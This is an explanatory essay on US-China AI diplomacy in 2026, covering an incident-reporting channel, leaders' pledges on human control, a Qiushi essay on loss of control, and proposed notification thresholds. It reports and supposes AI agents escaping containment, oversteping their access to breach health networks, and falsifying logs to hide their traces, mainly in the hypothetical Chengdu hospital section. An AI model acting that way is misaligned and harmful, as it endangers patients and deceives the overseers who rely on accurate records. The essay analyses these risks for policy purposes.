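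A few hours later, Xi stood beside Trump at the White House and called for making sure that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to the translation in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Roytburg thought this echoed the previous day's UN Security Council session, where Yoshua Bengio had said AI must remain under human control. The Chinese committee had already used the wording in 2021.

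Trump was also wrong to claim that China wanted to leave AI as it was. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow binding rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their models. Although much of that system exists to control what people read, a government that reviews models before the public can use them does not share Trump's position.

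Xi's sentence about human control also served Chinese interests. He was asking Washington to loosen its controls on advanced chips, and in July China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The sentence let him present China as the responsible power while committing it to little, because he proposed no limit on training and no inspection of any laboratories. According to Financial Express' *US-China talks*, he described competition between the two economies as a race in which each tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers.

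The heads of two American companies wanted more than either president offered. At the Security Council, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and finally a global system of alerts. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Trump and Xi took up alerts between their two countries, without the verification. Kratsios set a limit even on that, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

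### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said officials would use the occasion to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. Three days before the meeting, the incident channel was still not working, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)).

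The two countries were still competing. That week the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, responded to the supply-chain declaration by calling AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objecting to "exclusive groupings".

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but he did not describe any of them. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told a Fox News correspondent that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". This was a change from September, when he had wanted to leave things as they were.

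Bessent was more specific, telling the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said this meant that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

The two promises are very different. Taken literally, the first would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, because the machine decides to shoot. An air force could keep the second by having a general approve a campaign on Monday and letting software choose every target until Friday. Neither defines involvement, and an officer who has four seconds to accept a machine's recommendation is involved only in a weak sense. Wiener raised that problem in 1960, when he warned that a machine might finish acting before people understood what it was doing.

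The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This describes what Xi asked for and does not mention the armed forces. News reports of the agreement on military decisions rely on Bessent's interview. The Epoch Times asked the White House about the agreement and had received no reply when it published Frudd's article. The Lima promise of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments had published it.

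American military policy is another reason for caution. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. In June Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in the armed forces, but Congress has passed neither. By supporting them, Trump could give his side of the promise legal force without waiting for Xi.

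Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. He argued that the United States must stay ahead because attacks using AI came from Chinese models, and that American laboratories were the best defence. However, Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to use closed American models to fight off OpenAI's models that summer. He said the closed models' safeguards blocked his staff, who then turned to an open Chinese model.

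### The essay in *Qiushi*

The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay thus combined Good's 1965 prediction with the fear expressed in the 2023 statement on extinction.

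Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. His comment appeared in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. His claim depends largely on the outlet's authority, because the standards committee had written about AI seizing control from people two years earlier. The committee's readers were mostly engineers and regulators, whereas party officials across the country read *Qiushi*, which regularly prints Xi's own speeches.

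An essay there is a sign of what officials may now discuss, and perhaps of what some leaders believe, but it does not commit the government to anything. Treating the essay as state policy could repeat the CIA's mistake about Soviet cybernetics. A Chinese law or budget that dealt with loss of control would be better evidence of policy.

### If an agent broke into a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that finds weaknesses in computer networks. The agent gets out of its test environment, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and copies staff passwords. In trying to hide its traces, it locks doctors out of the patient records for a day.

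In a similar incident, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to falsify the logs, so in the Chengdu case the company might not notice the break-in, or might unknowingly give its government a false account.

If the company did notice, no general federal law would require it to tell Washington. A 2025 California law requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but it covers loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so a day without patient records might not qualify. The Chinese government would probably hear first, because operators of important networks there must report serious cyber incidents within hours. Its investigators would see an intrusion from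 American computers, with no way of knowing whether a company had lost control of an agent or an intelligence service had attacked a hospital.

The channel exists for this situation, but nothing either government has published would require anyone to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

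| Open question | What specialists have suggested |
|---|---|
| How bad must it be? | Triolo: an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution: serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital |
| Do deliberate attacks count? | Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in research from attacks that someone intends |
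| Who makes the call? | Triolo: technical staff at an existing safety institute or a new regulator. Sisson: the leaders themselves should hear quickly if nuclear command systems are affected |
| How soon, and with what details? | None of them gave a time limit or a list |

In the Chengdu case, the threshold would determine when the United States had to notify China. Triolo's suggestion would require notice once the agent was inside the network, while Chan's would allow the United States to wait until the hospital lost its records. By then Beijing might have begun to retaliate.

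If a Chinese AI agent broke into a hospital in Ohio, Washington might learn of the attack late, because American hospitals can take up to 60 days to report a large breach of patient data to the Department of Health and Human Services. It would also be hard to tell whose agent it was. Anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models, and a criminal in a third country might be running one on rented American computers. Neither government has said whether the duty to warn would fall on the country that built the model, the country where it ran or the country of the person who started it.

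### The case against the channel and the case for it

Sceptics can point out that the Geneva talks ended after one meeting. They can also point to February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, although the two ministries had a telephone link for such moments. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

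Each government also has reasons to keep quiet. Notifying the other would reveal which company had failed and perhaps how its systems worked, and would mean admitting to something that may be a crime in the other country. A dishonest government might use the channel to pass off espionage as an accident. The other side would want evidence, such as the agent's logs, that companies and intelligence services rarely hand over.

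A more basic limit of the channel as a response to superintelligence is that it would carry news of an accident only after it had happened. The warning since Good has been that people may have no second chance with a sufficiently capable machine. The channel also would not slow the race, and Trump's view that "whoever wins SI wins" is a reason to speed it up.

Most supporters of the channel expected only limited benefits from it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said that discussing how each country sees the risks was "low-hanging fruit". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Triolo thought an incident channel could stay useful when relations were tense if both sides protected sensitive information.

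The hospital case supports them. Even if the two governments distrust each other about the race, both can benefit from learning that an intrusion was an accident, and both would suffer if one mistook it for an attack. A Cold War agreement from 1971 is a closer model than the "red telephone" that Berkowitz (2026) mentions in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. The agreement did not stop either country from building missiles, but unlike the agreement of September 2026, it specified which incidents they had to report.
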